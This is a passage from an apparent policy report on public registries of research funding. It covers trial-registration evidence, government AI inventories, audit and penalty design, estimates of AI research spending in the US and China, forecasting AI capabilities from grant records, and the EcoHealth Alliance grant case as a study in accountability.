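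Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

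Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If the researchers had been free to make one of those measures the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. Newer trials might have succeeded less often because they compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Journals' preference for positive results would have raised the success rate rather than lowered it.

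The comparison still can't prove that registration caused the drop. The registered trials are all newer than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could produce the same pattern. Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became directly involved in running most of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

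Their own list of trials adds another reason for doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so researchers must have registered them partway through. Some of those teams had probably chosen their main outcome years before registering. The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome. A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, ideally with registration assigned at random.

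Registration probably accounts for some of the drop, since the mechanism is simple and the twelve secondary results fit it well. The same mechanism could work in an AI registry. If a funder wrote in 2027 that a project's software would generate attacks, it could not easily claim in 2030 that the project had always been only about defense. For this to work, the registry would have to keep every earlier version of the entry, with its date.

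### Government lists of AI systems

A presidential order of December 2020 required US agencies to list the ways they use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) checked the results at 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 lists gave all the required information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors.

Many of the errors were basic. Agencies did not give the stage of development for 346 uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage, which was not one of the choices. Its officials explained that none of the choices fitted and the form had no "other" option. The State Department later removed 15 uses because they were not AI. Four agencies had duplicate entries.

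The order had told agencies to leave out research and development, but nine agencies listed 277 research uses, more than a fifth of the total. The US Agency for International Development said its staff had listed theirs by mistake. The State Department said it had expected its research projects to come into use later. Both explanations are plausible, and both problems would arise in a research registry, whose staff would have to decide where research ends and everyday use begins.

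GAO compared the inventories with the instructions for filling them in. This is a good way to find blank fields and duplicates, but it can't find AI systems that an agency never listed, so an inventory missing half of its agency's systems could have passed. Later inventories are longer, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 uses, but agencies may be reporting better, using more AI, or both.

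The UK has a system with fewer and longer entries. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in November 2021, is a template for explaining how a public body uses an algorithm and how the algorithm affects decisions about people. Using it was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. Public bodies had published 53 of them in the previous twelve months and six in the two and a half years before that.

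The total reached 125 by April 2026, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy's unofficial *Algorithmic transparency corpus* had 136 records from 73 public bodies. That seems low, since the duty covers more than 40 departments and many of the several hundred public bodies attached to them. Some of the bodies covered may have no algorithm that meets the definition, and some of the 73 may have published voluntarily. Nobody outside government can tell whether a department with no records has nothing to report or hasn't reported yet.

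The government also promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every algorithm that departments had identified by March of that year, and the OECD article reports that it did. This is an achievement, but the target covered only the algorithms that departments had listed themselves, so a department that overlooked ten algorithms could publish no records for them and still meet the target.

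### Ways to get better entries

**A legal duty** is the most basic tool, and there is fairly good evidence that it helps even when enforcement is weak. The jump in British records is one example. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that British universities had put on the American registry. In October 2020, 1,468 of these trials were past the deadline without results, about 90% of those due. US law covered only four of them. A year earlier, 36% of the trials that the law did cover had no results. The two groups differ in other ways, and the universities may have published results in journals or European registries, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the law.

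A duty works better when people must comply before they can get something they want. In 2005 the main group of medical journal editors began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling participants, a rule described in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. The number of registered trials rose by 73% between May and October that year. This is probably the strongest evidence for any tool here, because the rise was sudden and came just as the rule took effect.

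Not everyone followed the rule. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance but had put results in the registry for only 46%, partly because posting results takes more work than registering. Timing probably matters too, because by the time results are due, researchers have spent the money and may already have published their paper.

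For AI awards, the obvious approach is to make payment conditional on registry entries. The agency's payment system could block the first installment until the award had a registry number, and the last until the researchers had added their test results. This would guarantee that an entry existed, but not that it was accurate. It also would not work for projects that a national laboratory funds from its general budget, because there is no separate payment to withhold. For those, the Energy Department could require a complete list of projects before approving the laboratory's next annual budget.

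A registry could automatically copy the recipient, amount and dates from the funder's award system, so researchers would have to write only what nobody else knows, such as the purpose and the planned computing. The form could also reject blank fields and impossible answers, which would have prevented many of the errors GAO found, as long as it had an "other" option. But automation also spreads mistakes, and is the reason some Pentagon agreements still name a consortium's manager instead of the organization doing the research.

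The best evidence for using a second source comes from income tax. The US tax agency estimates that people fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. A research registry could get a similar second report from a cloud company or supercomputing center, which knows how much computing a project used.

**Reminders and public lists** are cheap. In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials with apparently missing or unfinished results. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects it to produce hundreds of missing results and says that similar reminders have worked well in Europe. Christopher Morten, the New York University lawyer behind the petition for fines, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED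 plans to count how many of the results appear, which would help show whether the messages worked.

*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a site from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late. The site exists because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Goldacre (2015) had argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* for audits of this kind and for holding individuals accountable. Universities plausibly want to avoid appearing near the top of such a list, but there is no clear evidence of how much the list has changed behavior. DeVito and colleagues say only that it may help until regulators enforce the law.

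### Audits and penalties in the pathogen policy

The July 2026 pathogen policy relies more on checks and punishment. The U.S. Government review body can audit a random selection of researchers' denials, up to 25% a year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none in a given year and still comply.

Suppose the body does audit the full 25%, and the auditors recognize 60% of the false denials they read. A laboratory that signs one false denial has a 15% chance of being caught, and one that signs five has a 56% chance of being caught at least once. These odds would deter most people if the penalty were serious and they believed the government would apply it.

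Even small random audits can also be used to estimate how many projects are missing from the registry. If auditors check a random 300 of 10,000 denials that a project belongs in the registry and find that all are correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the denials, or 100, are false. Checking only suspicious cases would catch more false denials per audit, but auditors would learn little about the rest. The estimate will also be too low if auditors fail to recognize false denials.

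Tax research also offers some support for audits. In a large Danish experiment, people randomly selected for a tax audit later reported more of the income that only they knew about. Audits made no difference to the reporting of income that employers and banks had already disclosed. An AI registry should therefore fill in what it can automatically and reserve audits for judgments about purpose and risk.

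Under the policy, an agency may immediately revoke a violator's funding and bar the person or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Violations include a deliberately false denial. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a reason to check what their researchers sign. Researchers can also face these penalties for failing to recognize and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous, even though that could be an honest mistake.

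Recipients will also have to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A laboratory technician who knew about an unreported project would therefore have a financial reason to report it. Such reports could be more useful than another auditor, since insiders can see projects that never reached the registry.

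To win a case over a false answer, the government would have to show that the researcher knew the answer was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is hard to show when the answer depends on how "substantial risk" is defined. It would be much easier to prove that a researcher lied about whether a project used more than 10²⁴ operations.

These penalties have no track record yet, because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write them into awards. The trial registry gives reason to doubt they will be used, since its maximum fines are also very high and the FDA has never imposed one. An official may reasonably hesitate to end a university's funding for five years over one missing form. An AI registry would do better to apply a small penalty automatically, such as delaying a payment until the entry is complete, and reserve severe penalties for deliberate lies. Fines make little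 sense for the government's own laboratories, since the money would only move from one public budget to another. Naming the responsible official in a report to Congress would probably work better there.

### Testing a registry for gaps

The number of entries says little about completeness. Anyone judging a registry could instead work through these checks:

1. Compare the list of bodies that must report with the list of those that have. A body with no projects should have to file a signed statement to that effect, so that silence always counts as a failure to report.
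2. Count blank and meaningless answers, beginning with the fields that readers need most. For AI research those are probably the purpose, the computing and the reason the project is reportable.
3. Calculate the share of entries filed on time separately for each year's awards. Otherwise old projects that finally reported will hide delays among new ones.
4. Look at the government's own laboratories separately from universities and companies.
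5. Search the registry for projects found in an independent source.
6. Ask for the error rate from a random audit of projects that researchers said were not reportable.
7. Check that earlier versions of entries are still available, with dates.
8. Find out when an agency last withheld a payment or punished anyone for a missing entry.

The fifth check is the most informative one that outsiders can do without special access. Scientific papers usually name the body that paid for the research, so a reader can collect papers on reportable AI topics and check whether the registry lists the awards they mention. Suppose the registry has 800 entries and the papers lead to 200 awards that should be in it. If 150 of those are listed, the registry is about 75% complete, give or take 6 percentage points, and there are about 1,070 reportable awards in total.

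This estimate would probably overstate how complete the registry is, because researchers who publish openly are also more likely to file their entries, and a secret project may never lead to a paper. Papers also appear years after an award, so they test the registry as it was years earlier. For recent awards, a reader could check the registry against university press releases or lists of projects with time on public supercomputers. For example, the University of New Hampshire's announcement of its share of OMAI named a recipient that was missing from NSF's entry.

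Matching papers to awards is slow unless the papers give award numbers. By one measure, the California study found the trial's registration number in only 37% of published articles. A funder could require researchers to print the registry number in every paper the award supports, and software could then match papers to awards each month.

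## Using the records to forecast AI capabilities

A forecaster with a reasonably complete registry of AI awards could see which topics are attracting more money and which universities, companies and agencies have started working on them. The award dates would also give a rough idea of when to expect results. Because the registry would leave out privately funded research, it would barely help predict when a company will have a model that can, for example, carry out a cyberattack unaided. Even for a publicly funded project, an award shows only that a funder wants a capability and thinks the team has a chance of building it, and some teams will fail.

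### Turning awards into a measure of AI research

Most award databases have no field that marks a project as AI research, so analysts have to identify AI projects from the text of the records. The broadest attempt so far comes from Fundstat, an OECD project that analyzes award databases from many governments. *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* (Yamashita et al., 2021) presents Fundstat's AI results, which draw on 13 databases from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The American data came only from NIH and NSF, so awards from the Pentagon and the Energy Department are missing.

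*A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how the team built its list of search terms:

1. They combined two existing lists of AI terms, one from NIH's subject headings and one from an earlier research paper.
2. They used a program called word2vec to turn each term into a string of numbers, so that terms people use in similar ways get similar numbers.
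3. They did the same with the words in AI journals, and added the words that came out very close to terms already on the list.
4. They removed terms that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning on the award databases, to pick up the terms that applicants use.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, such as "machine learning", and ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also mean a network of living cells.

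A project counted as AI-related if its abstract contained one core term or two ambiguous ones. "Neural network" was an ambiguous term, so a grant to study a neural network in mice would count only if its abstract used another term on the list.

Some funders keep their project data confidential. The OECD can send these funders its code to run, and they return only the results. A defense ministry could run the code on classified awards and publish a trend in military AI research without releasing any abstracts.

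AI-related funding in the 13 databases rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of this rise came from databases that had no data for the early years. Among the funders with a long enough common record, the total rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15% a year. The full series grew 17% a year, so the gaps don't change the growth rate much. By 2019, NSF, the UK research councils, the UK's innovation agency and the Dutch Research Council were each spending between 10% and 15% of their research money on AI. NSF's share was 1.1% in 2001, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute in Washington.

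The main problem for forecasting is that the definition includes projects that use existing AI tools to do something new in another field, such as medicine. If a hundred more biologists use a standard image classifier to count cells, the total goes up, but AI hasn't become more capable. The team did sort the projects by topic afterwards, and found that about half of the 13 funding streams mostly paid for applications.

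The two-term rule, the pruning and the common set of funders all guard against false increases, but none of them can reveal an AI project whose abstract uses no term on the list. According to Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders* (2021), the OECD warned that its estimate might not accurately reflect AI funding, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Fundstat's AI series stops in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Its later papers cover other subjects, including pandemic research in *Measuring governments’ R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023). The method has improved, though. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on researchers' own judgments of which social goals their work served. A registry that required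 researchers to state a project's purpose would supply the same kind of training data for AI.

Language models can now replace the word list. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to screen the titles, abstracts and subject terms of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025. They told it to count a project only if AI had a substantive role, and it selected 9,363, or 15.9%. They considered keywords alone unreliable because biomedical abstracts often mix AI terms with ordinary statistics. A second pass recorded what each project used AI for, which would let a forecaster separate new methods from routine applications. But the screening of biology preprints showed how much such counts can depend on the choice of model. A forecaster who switches to a newer model would need to rerun it on earlier years too,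 because a difference between models may otherwise look like a trend in the research.

### Estimating Chinese spending from open budgets

China's finance ministry publishes totals for research spending without saying how much goes to AI. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates the AI share. It starts with the ministry's 2018 figures of $9.4 billion for basic research and $53.9 billion for applied research and development. For each figure, it uses a program with better records and assumes that the program's AI share is typical.

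For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search of grant titles and abstracts put AI's share of the funding at 3.1%. The foundation's own statistics put it at 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. Acharya and Arnold settled on a range of 1% to 3%.

For applied work, they read calls for proposals under the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. They counted 22 as AI under a strict rule that required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks, and 85 under a looser rule that also accepted robotics, autonomy and "smart" systems. They converted these counts to money, trimmed the upper figure, and estimated that AI made up 3% to 10% of applied spending. They then multiplied the shares by the ministry's totals to get an estimate of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion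 for civilian AI research.

The military estimate is much weaker. The ministry's total for science and technology included $44.8 billion with no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this money could be military, that 60% of it was for research, and that AI made up between 1% and 10% of that research. This added between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion to their estimate, for an overall range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, which they gave with "very low certainty".

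Even so, the estimate was useful. In 2018 a US Air Force general had said that Chinese spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often treated this as public research spending. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, it makes that reading look implausible.

Two months later, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, checked some of the same programs using the US government's narrower definition of AI. They found $24 million of AI research in the National Key R&D Programs, compared with CSET's $62 million to $267 million, although they had examined considerably more spending. They concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total from public data, because the two best-documented programs make up only about 10% of China's civilian public research. By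 their figures, the AI projects CSET had identified in those programs were worth roughly a twentieth of its civilian estimate, and CSET had extrapolated the rest.

Most of the more recent figures measure something else. The South China Morning Post reports that CSET later examined more than 18,300 public contracts from the Chinese military and concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Acharya and Arnold had left such funds out because the companies probably spend only a fraction of the money on research. *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026) reports a 10% rise in the central government's science and technology budget, which covers every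 field.

### One five-year trend, counted four ways

American budget figures show how easily a trend can change with the counting. According to Colvin and colleagues, the official plan for fiscal 2020 had $654.4 million for civilian projects mainly about AI and another $319.1 million for AI work in other categories, a total of $973.5 million. The National Science and Technology Council's estimate for fiscal 2025, without the Defense Department, is $3,336.8 million. These are program budgets rather than sums of individual awards, but anyone adding up awards has to make the same choices. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

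| What the analyst counts | Fiscal 2020, planned | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related civilian research | 973.5 | 3,336.8 | 3.4 times as much |
| Only projects mainly about AI in 2020, everything in 2025 | 654.4 | 3,336.8 | 5.1 times as much |
| Civilian research, with NIH missing in 2025 | 973.5 | 2,071.9 | 2.1 times as much |
| Civilian research plus the Defense Department | about 4,970 | 4,191.3 | 16% less |

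The first row is the best of the four and gives growth of about 28% a year. This probably overstates real growth somewhat, because the 2020 figure is planned spending, which agencies often exceed in priority areas, and the figures aren't adjusted for inflation. Program managers may also have become more willing to describe their work as AI.

Changing the definition partway through raises the measured growth to a factor of five. An analyst who applied CSET's strict rule to the Chinese calls for proposals one year and its generous rule the next would count almost four times as many AI projects, even if the calls were identical.

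The last row is the most misleading. Its 2020 figure includes $4 billion that Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, counted as planned Pentagon research on AI and machine learning. MIT Technology Review also noted that defense made up most of the planned AI budget that year. But the official estimate for the Defense Department in 2025 is only $854.5 million. The two figures probably cover different things, since military AI research surely didn't shrink by almost four-fifths while the Pentagon was signing agreements with the leading AI companies. One may include a whole drone program, for example, and the other only its software research.

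A registry would let anyone apply a new definition to every past entry and recalculate the whole series, which is impossible with published totals. Analysts should report the trend for a fixed set of agencies, as the OECD did, and show it under both a strict and a generous definition.

### How far ahead of results grants appear

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that NSF and NIH grants seem to produce a meaningful share of their total papers within the first year or two. Capabilities that matter outside the laboratory can take far longer to appear. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* describes how public money supported the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, as well as neural networks, which companies turned into today's products decades later. A forecaster using those early award records could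 have identified the right subjects but misjudged the dates by forty years.

The most detailed evidence on the lag for whole topics comes from biomedicine. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, built software that reads biomedical papers and lists topics that seem about to grow. A topic counts as a success if the yearly number of papers on it at least triples, to 100 or more, between the year before the list and three years after it. The successes on the lists for 2017 to 2022 had 63 distinct names, and Gracia searched the grants of eight funders for the first mention of each.

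NIH named 56 of the 63 topics in a grant before the software listed them, by a median of 57.6 months. NSF named 42 early, by a median of 47 months, and the European Commission named 46, by a median of 29 months. So funders often pay for work on a topic two to five years before its growth is visible in the literature. These medians leave out topics that a funder named late or never, and they measure the lead from the first grant that mentions a topic, even in passing.

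Gracia's first figure for NIH was 87.6 months, about thirty months too long. Gracia had dated each project by its first year but used the text of later renewals, so an abstract written in 2020 could be treated as if it were from 2010. An AI registry that overwrote old descriptions would lead forecasters to make the same mistake.

Early grants are less impressive as predictions, because funders also name many topics early that never take off. Gracia took the topics that each funder named in the most grants, up to twenty a year, and checked how many succeeded. A random choice from the same candidates would have succeeded 22.3% of the time. NIH's most-funded topics succeeded 20.8% of the time, NSF's 25.8%, and those of the European Commission and the UK's research funder 35.8%. Only the European Commission and the UK funder did clearly better than chance. Topics on the software's lists succeeded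 70.8% of the time.

That last number needs a lot of caution because Gracia has a financial interest in the company that sells the software's lists, developed the software already knowing these outcomes, and hasn't published how it works. The search also required exact topic names, so it may have missed grants that describe an idea before it has a settled name. But the comparison between funders and chance is informative. The candidates had already passed a filter based on papers, and 22.3% of them succeeded, compared with about 1.4% of all topics. After that filter, counting grants seems to add little.

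The date of a topic's first grant may predict its success better than the number of grants. Among topics that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, was funding, 31.9% of those with a first Wellcome grant less than two years old succeeded, compared with 18.2% of those whose first grant was at least five years old. NIH's grants show a similar gap. Gracia warns that the Wellcome result is close to noise, but a forecaster should probably pay more attention to topics that have just received their first awards than to those with the most money, because large totals mostly reflect old decisions. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) found that past funding was the best predictor of a topic's future funding, largely because many grants ran through both periods.

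Ofer and Linial (2023), in *Whats next?*, forecast the popularity of 125 mostly biological topics six years ahead. They found that patents from earlier years predicted the number of papers better than patents from the same year did. Awards could plausibly predict papers in a similar way. But they chose topics that are still active today, and leaving out the ones that disappeared makes forecasting look easier than it is.

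Gracia describes a 2026 study by Khanbayov and Kurban that provides a useful benchmark for forecasting AI topics from papers alone. They set their criteria using topics from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on 2023 to 2025. About 27% of the topics they flagged emerged, twice the base rate of 13.5%, and they flagged 63% of all the topics that emerged. Award data would have to improve on these numbers to be worth the trouble, and none of these studies measures whether it would.

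An analyst could run this test without much difficulty by going back to June 2021 and ranking AI topics twice, first using papers alone and then using papers and awards together. The analyst would then count how many of the top twenty topics in each ranking had tripled by 2024. The test would need to cover more than one year, since Gracia treats differences of less than about ten percentage points as noise even with 120 picks. The analyst should also fix the method before looking at the outcomes. When Gracia chose the best combination of methods after seeing the scores, it had 88 successes out of 120, but the same procedure run blind had 82.

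Award abstracts may also be getting less useful for spotting new ideas. Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more signs of AI-written text were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. NSF awards with high AI use scored about five points lower on a 100-point scale of distinctiveness than those with low AI use. Rewriting old abstracts with a language model hardly changed their scores, which suggests that the ideas are converging as well as the wording. This is only a correlation, and it disappeared when they used Google's Gemini as the reference for AI-written text.

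### Comparison with the indicators forecasters use now

People who forecast AI capabilities mostly watch computing power, benchmark scores and company spending, all of which have changed quickly. Worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The same report, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and computing, counts 1,618 American models released by 2025, up from 237 in 2018. China's count rose from 151 to 849 in three years. In March 2026, the best American model led its Chinese rivals on benchmarks by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

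| Indicator | What it shows best | When it becomes available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How large a model a developer can train | Often before training starts | Better methods can reach the same ability with less |
| Benchmark scores | What finished models can do | After training | A high score may not carry over to real work |
| Company spending | How much developers expect to grow | Before new data centers open | Much of it pays for serving customers |
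| Papers | Which methods are spreading | After the research | Companies and militaries can keep results secret |
| Award records | What governments want and who is working on it | Often years before the results | They cover few private projects and usually omit computing |

Computing power is the strongest of these predictors of general ability because scaling laws relate the two. No such law exists for research awards, so nobody can say how much better models will get if NSF spends another $100 million. A forecaster who already has good data on chips and benchmarks would hardly change a prediction about the next commercial model after reading every NSF abstract.

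### Where award records would add most

The records are probably most useful for forecasting **military AI**, because militaries don't put their systems on public leaderboards and often don't publish papers about them. Contracts can at least show who is involved. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most Chinese military AI awards were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. If ordinary commercial firms began to replace them, that would suggest the military was drawing on newer civilian technology. The American equivalent would be a run of awards to companies that had never worked for the Pentagon. The records would still omit secret programs, which could be the most advanced.

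If each registry entry also gave the planned computing, forecasters could estimate the largest model that any public project could train. For now they have to guess from the budget. For example, if half of OMAI's $152 million went to computing, at $140 million for 10²⁶ operations, the project could afford about 5 × 10²⁵ operations over five years. Training a single model with all of that would put it well over the EU's reporting threshold, but OMAI plans a family of models, so the largest will probably use much less. An estimate like this rules out some possibilities, but it doesn't show what the model will be good at.

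For academic methods, the case for using a registry depends on the test described above. A registry would give earlier notice that a group was working on, say, a new way to train models with less data, but it would not show which of a hundred such groups would succeed. Forecasters could still use it to decide whose papers to read first, a modest benefit that would take little effort.

Public records should cover more of the important research in countries where the state funds more of it. China is the obvious example, as Caixin Global's *China poised to overtake US as top public science funder* (2026) suggests that its public science budget will soon be the world's largest. China also publishes calls for proposals before it awards the grants. One call, translated by CSET as *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, offered funding for both large generative models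 and brain-inspired and cognitive approaches. A forecaster could infer that the Chinese government was not relying only on the methods that American companies favor. A later call put more weight on using AI for scientific discovery in fields such as fusion energy, according to the University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), although the individual grants were fairly small.

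Research grant databases don't cover the Chinese state's larger investments in AI. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, partly through dedicated national funds. An American or European registry law would not require China to publish anything, so forecasters would depend on what Chinese agencies chose to release. They should save copies of the funding calls and award lists while these are still online.

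## Using the records to hold funders to account

A forecaster benefits from an award record just by reading it, but holding a funder to account also requires the funder to change what it does. Most published information never leads to such a change.

### What has to happen after publication

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen policies that make organizations publish information in the hope of changing their conduct. Much of the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. When a policy did work, people noticed the information while they were making a decision, understood it, and could act on it without too much effort or expense. The organization then saw how these people were acting and had a reason to respond. If any of these steps fails, publishing the record does not change the organization's conduct.

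The best-known success is in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed a grade of A, B or C in the front window since 1998. The grade reflects an inspector's 100-point checklist, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Taubman Center. Diners can understand it without knowing anything about food safety, and can eat elsewhere if the grade is poor. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to changes in hygiene, and fewer people went to the hospital with foodborne illness.

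The health benefit of restaurant hygiene grades is doubtful. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues pointed out that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, so cases would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. Ho had also found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project (2015). Restaurants seem to care about their grades, but better grades don't always mean cleaner kitchens. A funding agency might similarly respond to a registry by writing blander entries.

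The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government used from 2002 to 2011 were a failure. Everyone could see that orange was worse than yellow, but the alerts rarely included advice on what to do, so most people learned to ignore them.

Taxpayers also can't switch to another NIH the way diners can switch restaurants, so a reader who objects to a grant has to persuade someone with authority over the funder. This extra step slows the process.

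### From a grant listing to a ban on federal funding

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied diseases that spread from animals to people. In May 2014 NIH's infectious disease institute gave it a five-year grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence", with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China as a partner. NIH listed the grant in RePORTER, where it attracted little attention outside the field for almost six years.

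In April 2020 White Coat Waste Project, a group that opposes public funding of animal experiments, drew attention to the grant, which it said it had traced through federal spending records. A reporter asked President Trump about the grant at a news conference on April 17, and he promised to end it. NIH terminated it a week later.

NIH responded very quickly, but it was wrong to terminate the grant. EcoHealth appealed, and in July NIH withdrew the termination and suspended the work instead, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025). The HHS Office of Inspector General later found the termination improper in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The public listing had let people attack the grant without giving them enough information to judge it.

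The more serious evidence was in NIH's files. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether EcoHealth's plan to build hybrid coronaviruses fell under the government's funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be dangerous and offered to stop if any grew unusually well. NIH let the work continue on the condition that EcoHealth would stop and report any hybrid that grew more than ten times better than its parent strain. NIH mistakenly left this condition out of the 2017 award notice, then restored it in 2018 as a requirement to notify the agency immediately.

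EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due at the end of September 2019. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021, and it arrived that August. NIH's reviewers concluded that one experiment had possibly exceeded the growth limit, and found no sign that EcoHealth had notified the institute.

Outsiders learned about the case in several ways:

| Information | How it became public |
|---|---|
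| Title, purpose, lead investigator and cost of the grant | NIH's award database |
| Wuhan scientists' part in the research | Papers that cited the grant by number |
| Full proposals and progress reports | The Intercept's lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, in 2021 |
| A rejected 2018 proposal to DARPA for further work on bat coronaviruses | A leak, in 2021 |
| The late report and the possible breach of the growth limit | NIH's letters to Congress in 2021, then the 2023 audit |
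| An NIH adviser's private emails about avoiding records requests | A House subpoena, in 2024 |
| The original laboratory notebooks | NIH asked for them but never received them |

The payments to Wuhan should have been easy to find, but according to the auditors, NIH had not made sure EcoHealth reported the required subaward data. In January 2022 the watchdog group Empower Oversight (2022) was still filing a records request for EcoHealth's monitoring forms on the Wuhan laboratory.

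A better registry could have revealed part of this much earlier. If NIH had published each grant's special conditions and the due date of its next report, anyone could have seen in October 2019 that a project with a safety condition had a late report. Perhaps nobody would have looked before the pandemic, but software could have flagged the missing report, since doing so requires no knowledge of virology.

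EcoHealth disputes two of the main findings. It says that it had reported the experiment a year earlier, and that it started filing the late report on time. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely than not described different experiments. The auditors did not judge the science themselves, but they found no evidence that EcoHealth had finished uploading the late report in 2019. The notebooks might show whether the experiments were the same, but EcoHealth had no copies, and by late January 2022 it had received no answer from Wuhan to NIH's latest request.

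Whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident is a separate question, and American intelligence agencies have disagreed about it. In 2024 Democratic staff on the House subcommittee concluded that EcoHealth did not cause the pandemic but did engage in "questionable professional conduct".

The penalties came slowly. NIH ended the Wuhan subaward in August 2022, and HHS debarred (banned) the Wuhan institute from federal funding in September 2023. HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years in January 2025, more than a decade after the original award. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) credits the committee's own investigation. The HHS memorandum cites House reports from both parties, but it also cites the audit, NIH's correspondence and several RePORTER entries, so Congress probably deserves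 only part of the credit.

NIH, the funder, faced lighter consequences than EcoHealth, its grantee. The auditors concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research, and NIH generally accepted their recommendations. EcoHealth lost its federal funding and repaid $89,171 in costs that the auditors had disallowed. A registry meant to hold funders to account could easily lead to penalties only for grantees.

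### Asking biosafety committees for their minutes

NIH requires the institutions it supports to have a biosafety committee, which reviews experiments with genetically modified organisms. The committees have to keep minutes and give them to anyone who asks. In January 2004, Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, tested whether they would by faxing nearly 400 committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings.

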